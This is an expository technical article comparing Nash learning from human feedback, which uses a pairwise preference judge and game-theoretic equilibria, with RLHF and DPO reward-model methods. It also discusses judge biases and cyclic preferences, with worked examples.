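# Fine-tuning language models as a game refereed by a preference judge, and how it compares with reward-model methods

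## Background: training on human comparisons, and the game theory needed

Preference fine-tuning adjusts a language model that already writes fluent text so that people like its answers better. The training data are comparisons in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Developers can use these comparisons in two broad ways. The older is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward model that gives a single response a numerical score, then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. The other is to fit a preference judge, a function that takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that a person prefers the first, and to treat training as a game in which the judge compares competing responses. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) takes this second approach. A policy is the language model viewed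 as a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt, and NLHF looks for a policy that no rival policy beats more than half the time.

### Comparisons as data

The most direct way to teach a model to give good answers is to have people write some and train the model to imitate them. But for tone, politeness, safety and creativity, there is rarely one correct response that somebody could write out. A statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), gives this as one reason for learning from preferences. People can often recognise the better of two answers when they could not have written either.

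In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on human judgments of video clips one or two seconds long. They asked people to compare clips rather than score them because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. In their own tests, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from the true scores on the robot tasks, but neither was consistently better on Atari.

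Later measurements mostly favour comparisons. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, annotators agreed with one another more when they compared pairs than when they rated single items. People use a rating scale differently, and comparing pairs removes most of that difference. One annotator's average rating was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of ratings at the ends of the scale ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators. The result may not be limited to aesthetic taste, since *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports a similar one for written advice judged by language models. Two models agreed on which response was better 87.7% of the time when they compared responses directly, and 74.6% when they scored each one separately.

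Comparisons have their own faults. Seeing two responses side by side can lead a judge to give too much weight to small differences in tone or style, as *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found for model judges. A simple choice between two responses also doesn't record how strongly the person prefers one, so some teams ask for the strength of the preference too. The human evaluation in *Command A* (2025), a technical report on an enterprise model, used five options, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and counted a tie as half a win.

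A typical record contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline, while the rejected one advises the student to say that they were busy and that the professor will have to deal with it.

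Most pairs are less lopsided than that, and the labels are noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first said "much better" and 58.6%, not far above a coin toss, where they had said "slightly better". The sample is tiny, but it illustrates that a preference probability of 0.6 can describe one person's inconsistency as well as disagreement between people.

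### RLHF, step by step

The standard recipe took shape in two OpenAI papers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts, using 64,832 comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to general requests and produced InstructGPT. The models are long out of date, but the 2026 tutorial by Zeng and colleagues still presents the same three steps with the same formulas.

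The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good responses, usually from people and sometimes from a stronger model, and train the pretrained model to make those responses more probable. Training minimises the average of $-\log \pi(y\mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability the policy gives to $y$. InstructGPT used about 13,000 training prompts for this step. Further training starts from the resulting model and has to stay close to a frozen copy of it, called the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

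In the second step the SFT model writes several responses to each prompt, and people compare them. Ouyang and colleagues showed each labeler between four and nine responses to rank, because a ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons at once: 36 from a ranking of nine. They then trained a reward model, a language model whose last layer outputs one number $r(x,y)$ in place of the next word. To connect scores with choices they needed an assumption, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

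$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ is the probability that a person prefers response $y$ to response $y'$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73% and a two-point lead gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues note that Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. To fit the scores, developers minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score for a prompt leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

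Under this assumption, if A leads B by one point and B leads C by one point, A must lead C by two. The model then predicts that people will prefer A to C 88% of the time, even if nobody compared them. The assumption lets a reward model generalise from few comparisons, but it also rules out any pattern of preferences that does not fit on a single scale. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they learned from 72.4% of the time and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so there was little room for improvement on that data.

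The third step trains the policy to maximise the score, minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big) \Big]$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the new policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy shifts probability to responses that are very unlikely under the reference policy. The coefficient $\beta$ controls the strength of the penalty. Both OpenAI papers optimised this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that keeps each update small.

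Without the KL penalty, training goes wrong. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies with progressively weaker penalties and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but with more, human approval fell behind the reward model's predictions, and eventually people liked the higher-scoring summaries less. A reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it learned from, and a policy trained without the penalty soon produces different ones. Christiano and colleagues had earlier seen a cruder case in the game Pong, where an agent with a reward model fitted only to early play avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same volley went on forever. The penalty also keeps the outputs varied, because a policy that only maximised the score would give the top-scoring response every time.

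The objective has an exact solution, which later methods lean on:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by its score. A one-point lead in score multiplies a response's odds against another by about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. A response that the reference policy never gives still has zero probability, however high its score.

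In practice, teams rarely run the three steps only once. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production teams keep updating the comparisons and the reward model as the policy changes. The method became well known through an early result in which labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

### DPO, and preference training in 2026

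Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the separate reward model. They took the exact solution above and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it sums over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. Substituting the result into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

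$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) minimises this loss over a fixed set of comparisons, without a reward model or sampling new responses during training. Each step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and the update is strongest where the policy still ranks the pair in the wrong order. DPO still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption. Its policy implicitly assigns a score to every response, so DPO, like RLHF, cannot represent preferences that no set of scores can reproduce.

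DPO takes less computation than full RLHF, but it constrains the policy less. Zeng and colleagues repeat a small example with three possible responses, where the reference policy never gives the third and the data contain only one comparison, in which the first beats the second. The DPO loss depends only on how the first two compare, so a policy can minimize it by never giving the second response and moving much of its probability to the third, which the data don't cover. The full RLHF objective prevents this. They also cite a test on a public dialogue dataset in which GPT-4, as judge, preferred the PPO-trained model's output in 42% of cases and the DPO model's in 30%, with the rest ties. Rafailov and colleagues, with models of up to six billion parameters, had found DPO at least as good as PPO. The choice between them probably depends on how well the fixed comparisons cover the responses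 the policy will later produce.

By 2026, preference training is one of several stages of post-training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, groups RLHF and the relatives of DPO as preference fine-tuning. His course slides list it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, for instance by running code against tests. For reasoning and agent work, teams often skip preference tuning and go straight from an instruction-tuned model to verifiable rewards, according to the handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026).

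Other pipelines still train on preferences. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how the open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 went through SFT, then DPO, then training with verifiable rewards. The open recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) has an RLHF stage that scores the policy's own fresh responses with a public reward model. Humans also make fewer of the comparisons now. For 125,000 of OLMo 3's pairs, the developers simply took a large model's response as the winner and a very small model's as the loser. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after the DPO stage. Rule-based rewards alone were not enough for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that mixed languages in its answers. Zeng and colleagues report that its developers added supervised and preference-based training at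 the end to fix this in DeepSeek-R1.

### Rock-paper-scissors

The alternative to a reward model needs a little game theory, and rock-paper-scissors has nearly all of it. Count a win as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0. The table gives the payoff of the player who picks the row:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| **Scissors** | 0 | 1 | ½ |

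The two players' payoffs always add up to 1, so one player can gain only what the other loses. A game whose payoffs have a fixed total is called a constant-sum game.

No single move is best, since every move loses to another. A player can do better with a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over moves. Someone who plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, can still be exploited, because an opponent who always plays paper averages 0.625 against them. But a player who chooses each move a third of the time averages exactly ½ against every opponent.

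Now suppose one player has to announce a strategy first. With single moves, going first is a disaster: the announcer gets 0 and the other player 1. With mixed strategies the disadvantage vanishes, because the announcer can name the equal mix and be sure of ½. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this holds for every two-player constant-sum game with finitely many moves. If $u(p,q)$ is the first player's average payoff when the players use the mixed strategies $p$ and $q$, his minimax theorem states

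$$\max_p \min_q u(p,q) = \min_q \max_p u(p,q)$$

The left side is what the first player can guarantee when the opponent knows $p$ and replies as well as possible. The right side is what the first player can get when the opponent has to commit first. A pair of strategies that attains this common value is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. When both players have the same moves and rules, neither has an advantage, so the value is half the total. An equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least this value, but it may not be the best reply to a particular opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the equal mix averages ½ against an opponent who always plays rock, while paper would win every round.

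### Scoring one response, or judging two

In the training version of this game, the moves are responses to a prompt, and the payoff is the probability that the judge prefers one response to the other. A policy is then a mixed strategy. Research on learning from comparisons called the solution a "von Neumann winner" before anyone applied it to language models. Rafailov and colleagues mention the term, which means a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other policy. NLHF looks for such a policy under a learned judge, with a KL penalty added.

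The two methods give different results when preferences form a cycle. Zeng and colleagues construct a case with three people and three responses. The first person ranks them $y_3, y_1, y_2$, the second $y_2, y_3, y_1$ and the third $y_1, y_2, y_3$. Each person is consistent, but as a group two thirds prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, two thirds prefer $y_2$ to $y_3$, and two thirds prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$. No scores can reproduce these preferences, because $y_1$ would have to score above $y_2$, $y_2$ above $y_3$ and $y_3$ above $y_1$. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Since the reward is then equal for all three, the policy stays at the reference policy. A preference judge can represent the group's preferences directly. The game it defines is a milder rock-paper-scissors, in which any single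 response loses to another two times in three, but an equal mix of the three loses to none.

How often real preferences form such circles is an empirical question, and using a judge that can represent them takes more computation. A reward model can rank nine responses in nine passes, one to score each. A judge that compares every pair makes 36 comparisons, and a response that does well in those may still do badly against a tenth response.

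## The preference judge: how it is built and how it errs

Every payoff in the training game comes from the preference judge, so an error in the judge changes the game itself. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024), which introduced NLHF, defines the judge's output for a prompt $x$ and two responses $y$ and $y'$ as $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$.

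### Building a judge

Munos and colleagues start with a language model and a prompt that asks which of two answers is better, 1 or 2. They then fine-tune the model on human comparisons with a cross-entropy loss, which is the average of

$$-\log P_\theta(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y_w$ for the response the person chose and $y_l$ for the other one. The loss is small when the judge gives a high probability to the choices people made. A reward model minimises the same quantity, but its probability has to come from the difference between two scores. The judge has no such restriction.

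Some teams prompt a strong model without fine-tuning it. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave each of two outputs an identifier and asked GPT-4-Turbo which output followed the instruction better. They converted the model's probabilities for the two identifiers into a win rate, which gave them a graded preference.

A small model that only compares responses uses less compute. The widely used PairRM reads the prompt and both responses as a single sequence with separators between them, and a classifier at the last position predicts which response wins. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, object that such judges are designed ad hoc, since each team picks its own template and its own way to extract the preference.

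A shortcut is to have the judge rate each response separately instead of comparing pairs. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) reimplemented a game-based training method in which GPT-4o rates each response against a rubric, and the ratings replace the win rates that pairwise judging would give. Because ratings lie on a single scale, they can't represent cyclic preferences, which are the main thing that a pairwise judge can represent and a reward model can't.

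### Responses as vectors

Zhang and colleagues wanted a judge that could represent cycles but cost no more to run than a reward model. Their general preference model reads each response once, as a reward model does, but outputs a vector instead of a single number. In the simplest version the vector has two coordinates, so each response is an arrow of length one in a plane. If $y$ has the arrow $(v_1, v_2)$ and $y'$ has $(v'_1, v'_2)$, then

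$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(\lambda(x)\,(v_1 v'_2 - v_2 v'_1)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model and $\lambda(x)$ is a positive number, computed from the prompt, that sets how strong the preferences are. The expression in the inner brackets is the sine of the angle from the first arrow to the second, measured anticlockwise. A response therefore beats every response in the half-turn ahead of it and loses to every response in the half-turn behind it.

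Three responses placed at 0°, 120° and 240° form a cycle. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, because each is 120° behind the one it beats on the circle. The sine of 120° is 0.87, so with $\lambda = 1$ each response beats the next 70% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.8$ it wins two thirds of the time, which reproduces the previous section's cycle among three people, which no set of scores could fit.

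The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which the arrows may vary in length and every response has the same second coordinate $c$. The inner expression then becomes $c\,(v_1 - v'_1)$, a difference of scores. The tips of the arrows lie on a straight line that misses the origin, so no cycle is possible, because a cycle requires arrows that surround the origin. The full model adds up results from several planes, and Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough planes it can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which builds a training method on this judge, traces the algebra, which predates language models, to work that extended utility theory to preferences with cycles.

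In *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, Makhijani and Ugander (2018) proved that no parametric model that allows preference cycles has a concave log-likelihood. Concavity would guarantee that training can't get stuck at a fit that is only locally best. Large neural networks lack that guarantee anyway, so the result matters little for them in practice.

To test the model, Zhang and colleagues built four datasets with cyclic preferences. In one, honesty beats truthfulness, truthfulness beats helpfulness, and helpfulness beats honesty. The vector judge predicted 100% of the choices in all four datasets, while a reward model predicted between 50% and 62.9%. The test pairs came from the same data as the training pairs, in different combinations. Because the cycles were artificial, the experiment shows that the model can represent cyclic preferences, but not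 whether people have them.

On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the vector judge averaged 82.3% and a reward model 74.9% when both used a two-billion-parameter base. With an eight-billion-parameter base, the averages were closer, at 91.9% and 90.6%. The ability to represent cyclic preferences probably doesn't explain these gains, because each test item compares only two responses, and two scores can always put a single pair in the right order. A more flexible output may make a small model easier to fit.

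Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, found a weakness in the vector form. Suppose three responses form a cycle and a fourth is better than all of them. In a single plane the three arrows surround the origin, so wherever the fourth arrow goes, at least one of the three lies in the half-turn behind it and beats it. More planes make room for the fourth response, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of planes some longer cycle still crowds it out. Their remedy is to add an ordinary score to the vector term:

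$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y') + \text{vector term}\big)$$

With a high enough score, the fourth response can beat the other three while they still beat one another in a cycle. The reported improvement with the two-billion-parameter base is 1.23% on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test.

### Whose responses the judge learned from

Apart from the question of cycles in people's preferences, Munos and colleagues argue that a reward model, unlike an ideal judge, depends on the policy that wrote its training responses. Its score for a response is relative to the other responses in the data, much as a chess rating depends on the opponents a player has met.

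The three-response cycle shows how this can happen. Two thirds of people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, two thirds prefer $y_2$ to $y_3$, and two thirds prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$. Suppose the training pairs come from a policy that writes $y_2$ 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Nearly all informative comparisons then involve $y_2$, which usually loses to $y_1$ and usually beats $y_3$. The reward model's best-fitting scores put $y_1$ on top and predict that 76% of people prefer it to $y_3$, though only a third do. If the policy instead writes $y_3$ 90% of the time, the reward model puts $y_2$ on top, even though the people and responses are the same. In both cases, a judge with unlimited data learns the correct two-thirds figure for every pair.

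The example works only because no set of scores fits these preferences. If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, fitting it to enough comparisons from either policy would give the same score differences.

Munos and colleagues caution that with finite data or an imperfect model, a judge may still depend on the source of its training pairs, because its accuracy in any region depends on the number of training comparisons there. In the example, only about one in 37 informative pairs compares $y_1$ with $y_3$, so a real judge would be least accurate on that pair. Munos and colleagues still expect judges to depend on the data much less than reward models do, though they do not present this as a measured result. If they are right, a team that repeatedly collects new comparisons could extend its existing judge, whereas it would have to refit a reward model from scratch.

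The rest of their method is more cautious, and they justify the KL penalty partly by noting that the judge may be more accurate on responses like those of the reference policy. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026), which solves the game when the model answers instead of during training, builds the same concern into its definition of error. It measures a judge by its average squared error on pairs of responses written by the reference policy. A judge can do very well on that measure and still be badly wrong about responses the reference policy seldom gives, so the paper's performance bound gets worse as the reference policy covers the possible responses less well.

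### Swapping the responses

If 70% of people prefer $y$ to $y'$, then 30% prefer $y'$ to $y$. A judge ought to respect this:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = 1 - P(y' \succ y \mid x)$$

This property, called antisymmetry, implies that a response has a 50% chance of beating an identical copy, and it makes the two players' payoffs add up to 1. Munos and colleagues assume it.

Judges that read two responses in sequence have position bias: their preference depends on the order of the responses, because a language model treats what comes first differently from what comes second. Shuffling the order in the training data reduces the problem, but Zhang and colleagues report that the output remains highly asymmetric. Their vector judge avoids position bias by design, because it reads each response separately and swapping the two arrows only flips the sign of the sine of the angle between them.

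For other judges the usual repair is to ask twice, once in each order, and average:

$$\bar P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,P(y \succ y' \mid x) + 1 - P(y' \succ y \mid x)\,\big]$$

If a judge gives $y$ 90% when $y$ comes first and 30% when $y'$ comes first, the average for $y$ is 60%. Averaging over both orders makes the judge antisymmetric even if the original was not. Hosseini and colleagues halve the number of queries by judging each pair in only one order and setting the reverse probability to one minus the answer. This makes the two probabilities sum to one but doesn't remove any advantage from coming first.

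Position bias can be very large. Xu and colleagues compared responses from three models at a time and checked whether swapping the order reversed any of the three pairwise verdicts. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, at least one verdict reversed on more than 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo was much more consistent. Averaging over both orders cut the number of preference cycles by 17% to 44% for GPT-4-Turbo, compared with choosing the order at random, but slightly increased it for GPT-3.5-Turbo. After averaging removed GPT-3.5-Turbo's position bias, many of its preferences were close to 50%, where almost any small change can reverse the verdict. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more cycles.

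Response length is also known to influence the judge. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models by how often GPT-4-Turbo preferred their responses to a baseline's. This ranking had an 81.4% correlation with one based on human votes and already adjusted for style, which rose to 95.0% after a statistical correction for response length. This suggests, though indirectly, that length considerably affected the raw verdicts. Training can amplify the effect. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, policies trained for three rounds against a vector judge averaged 2,498 tokens per response, compared with 2,136 for those trained against a reward model and 1,959 before training.

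Judges also favour models trained on data that the judge or a related model generated, a bias called "preference leakage". Tsai and colleagues cite a measurement in which the average leakage score was about 24% when the same model generated the data and judged the results, and 3% to 9% when the two models only belonged to the same family. Tsai and colleagues' own main experiments had this problem, because GPT-4o supplied model answers, rated the training responses and judged the final comparison.

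Some of the judge's errors do more damage than others. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, prove that if a majority prefers one response to every other, the game without a KL penalty still selects it as long as the judge gets the direction of every majority right and outputs 0.5 for identical responses. Under these conditions, outputting 0.55 when the true value is 0.9 does no harm, but outputting 0.49 when it is 0.51 might change the winner. Position bias is therefore most dangerous on close pairs, where it can most easily reverse the judge's verdict.

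### Are preferences really cyclic?

The case for a judge over a reward model rests partly on cycles in comparison data, which can have several causes. One person's preferences may be cyclic. A group's preferences may be cyclic even though each member's are consistent, as with the three people above. Or the judge's comparisons may be inconsistent, in which case the cycle is an artefact that training should ignore.

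Preferences can fit the Bradley-Terry model poorly without forming a cycle. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C. These preferences rank A first, B second and C third, but Bradley-Terry scores that fit the first two figures predict 69% for the third. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) splits preferences into a part that fits on a scale and a circular part. A poor fit shows that the circular part exists, but a cycle appears only if that part outweighs the other.

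Noise produces cycles as well. Imagine somebody with a perfectly consistent ranking of A over B over C who picks the wrong response with probability $e$ in each comparison, independently. The choices form a cycle if only the comparison of A with C goes wrong, or if that is the only one that goes right. The two probabilities add up to

$$(1-e)^2 e + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e)$$

Pure guessing, with $e = 0.5$, gives a cycle in 25% of triples. In the small retest study described earlier, people repeated their choice 68% of the time, which is what an error rate of 20% would produce. That much noise alone would create cycles in 16% of triples. A study of human cycles would have to find a higher rate than this to show anything about the underlying preferences.

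Measured rates of cyclic preferences among people comparing language-model responses are hard to find. Munos and colleagues note that psychologists have debated since the 1960s whether individuals have cyclic preferences, but they give no rate, and Huang and colleagues likewise rely on the older literature. The usual ways of collecting comparisons can hardly reveal cycles. InstructGPT's labelers, for example, ranked the model's responses, and one person's ranking cannot contain a cycle.

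*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), a much larger collection of 1.3 million human preferences about long answers, has the same limitation. It draws heavily on Reddit and Stack Exchange. For those sites, a comment counts as preferred to an earlier one if it has a higher vote score. Vote scores lie on a single scale, so these preferences can't form a cycle either. Jahan and colleagues also found that a simple weighted score of nine features, such as completeness and coherence, predicted human choices about as well as leading language-model judges did. This is weak evidence against cycles, because about 70% of their sample came from the same vote scores.

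Cycles are more plausible in a group's preferences than in one person's, because they can arise when people with consistent preferences disagree. How often they should occur depends on assumptions about the population, which the theorems discussed later make explicit. There is as little evidence of group cycles among real raters of model responses as there is of individual cycles.

Language-model judges are easier to study because a researcher can ask them for all three comparisons in a triple. The table gives the share of triples in which a judge's preferences formed a cycle.

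| Judge | Cycles | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% | Xu and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.8% | *Pairwise or Pointwise?* |

The studies used different prompts and responses, so only figures from the same study are comparable, and all of these models are old. Still, GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycle rate was not far from the 25% that guessing would give. GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when the three competing models were about equally good. Training is likely to be closer to that harder case, because the judge often compares responses from a single policy.

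Position bias explains many of these cycles, but Xu and colleagues still found some with GPT-4-Turbo on instructions where swapping the order of the responses changed none of the verdicts. They suggest that the judge applies different criteria to different pairs when the responses are close in quality. Averaged over all the instructions, no three of the 20 models beat one another in a circle, but a milder inconsistency remained in the win rates. GPT-4-Turbo's responses tied with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's beat Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time. A consistent scale would therefore predict that GPT-4-Turbo's responses also beat Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time, but they did so 72% of the time.

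Stronger models seem to be more consistent. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measured the choices of 20 models and found that cycles became rarer as general capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. Without the six models that had the strongest position bias, the correlation was −0.60. The models were choosing which questions or tasks they preferred, not judging responses, so the trend may not fully carry over to judges.

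Even a judge's own cycles may come from a mix of rankings that are each consistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a model may draw on different rankings when asked the same thing repeatedly. Pooling its answers can then produce a cycle, just as pooling three people's votes can. If so, the line between a judge that contradicts itself and one that represents a divided population is blurry, and a team cannot tell which it has from the cycle rate alone. It would also need repeated human comparisons of the same triples.

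### What pairwise judging costs

Scoring $K$ responses takes $K$ runs of a reward model, while comparing every pair takes $K(K-1)/2$ runs of a judge, or twice that to run each pair in both orders. For 64 responses, that means 2,016 or 4,032 judge runs instead of 64 reward-model runs.

The vector judge avoids most of this computation. It runs once per response, and each comparison after that is a short calculation with two vectors. Huang and colleagues' version needs only one extra number per response. Rating responses one at a time, as Tsai and colleagues did with GPT-4o, also needs only $K$ ratings, but it forces all responses back onto a single scale.

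A training run doesn't always need to compare every pair of responses. In the method of Munos and colleagues, each update compares one response from the current policy with one from its opponent. If a method samples many responses to a prompt and compares each with all the others, the number of comparisons grows quadratically with the number of responses. A team can instead compare each response with only a few others, which takes fewer calls to the judge but gives a noisier estimate of the response's win rate.

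## The game and its equilibrium

With a judge in place, the training game takes one line to define. Two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, each write a response to the same prompt, and the first player's payoff is the judge's probability that the first response is better. Averaged over prompts and over the responses the policies might write, this is the win rate of $\pi$ over $\pi'$:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x),\; y' \sim \pi'(\cdot\mid x)}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

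Munos and colleagues look for the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

The solution is the policy with the highest win rate against its own most successful rival.

Both players are generators. In *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) describe each player's strategy as an entire language model. The judge, acting as referee, stays fixed during play and has no strategy or payoff of its own. The game therefore differs from adversarial training in which a generator competes with a classifier that is learning to detect its outputs. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove that the game always has an equilibrium in which both players use the same policy, so one model can play both sides.

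### Why the solution wins at least half the time

If the judge is antisymmetric, the two players' win rates add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum. It is also symmetric, because both players choose from the same set of policies and the same judge compares their responses.

Let $v$ be the highest win rate the first player can guarantee, that is, $\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$. By symmetry the second player can also guarantee $v$, which holds the first player to $1 - v$, so $\min_{\pi'} \max_\pi P(\pi \succ \pi') = 1 - v$. The two quantities are equal by von Neumann's minimax theorem, so $v = 1 - v$ and $v = \tfrac12$. The policy $\pi^*$ therefore wins at least half the time against every rival. No policy can guarantee more, since a rival could copy it.

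The guarantee covers only wins according to the judge. The theorem assumes a finite set of responses, which a cap on length provides, and players who can mix responses in any proportions. A network of fixed size may not be able to represent the right mixture for every prompt. Liu and colleagues also consider only policies whose responses the supervised fine-tuned model could have produced, so their guarantee doesn't cover a rival policy that can give other responses.

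Although the win rate is an average over prompts, no rival can beat $\pi^*$ on any single prompt, as long as policies can answer each prompt independently. If a rival did, a policy that copied the rival on that prompt and $\pi^*$ on all others would beat $\pi^*$ more than half the time overall, which is impossible.

### Three responses and three types of user

Munos and colleagues illustrate the equilibrium with three responses and three types of user. Each type has a firm preference within one pair of responses and chooses either response half the time in the other pairs. In this example, 23.3% of users firmly prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$, 38.3% prefer $y_1$ to $y_3$, and 38.3% prefer $y_3$ to $y_2$.

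When $y_2$ meets $y_1$, it gets all of the first group and half of everybody else, which is 61.7%. The other win rates follow in the same way. Each row of the table gives one response's results:

| | against $y_1$ | against $y_2$ | against $y_3$ | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 50% | 38.3% | 69.2% | 52.5% |
| $y_2$ | 61.7% | 50% | 30.8% | 47.5% |
| $y_3$ | 30.8% | 69.2% | 50% | 50% |

The preferences form a cycle, so any single response loses to another. The equilibrium mixes them, giving $y_1$ and $y_2$ with probability 0.383 each and $y_3$ with probability 0.233. Its win rate against each response is:

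- against $y_1$: $0.383 \times 0.5 + 0.383 \times 0.617 + 0.233 \times 0.308 = 0.5$
- against $y_2$: $0.383 \times 0.383 + 0.383 \times 0.5 + 0.233 \times 0.692 = 0.5$
- against $y_3$: $0.383 \times 0.692 + 0.383 \times 0.308 + 0.233 \times 0.5 = 0.5$

A rival that mixes the three responses also gets 50%, because its result is an average of these.

A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to comparisons of uniformly sampled pairs gives scores of about 0.1 for $y_1$, 0 for $y_3$ and −0.1 for $y_2$. These scores predict that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ 55% of the time, but it loses 61.7% of the time. Munos and colleagues prove a result that explains this error. With unlimited data, the fitted model reproduces each response's average win rate against the policy that wrote the training responses, so it ranks responses by that average. The highest average is 52.5%, for $y_1$. A policy that maximises the reward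 without a penalty therefore always gives $y_1$, and loses to a policy that always gives $y_2$.

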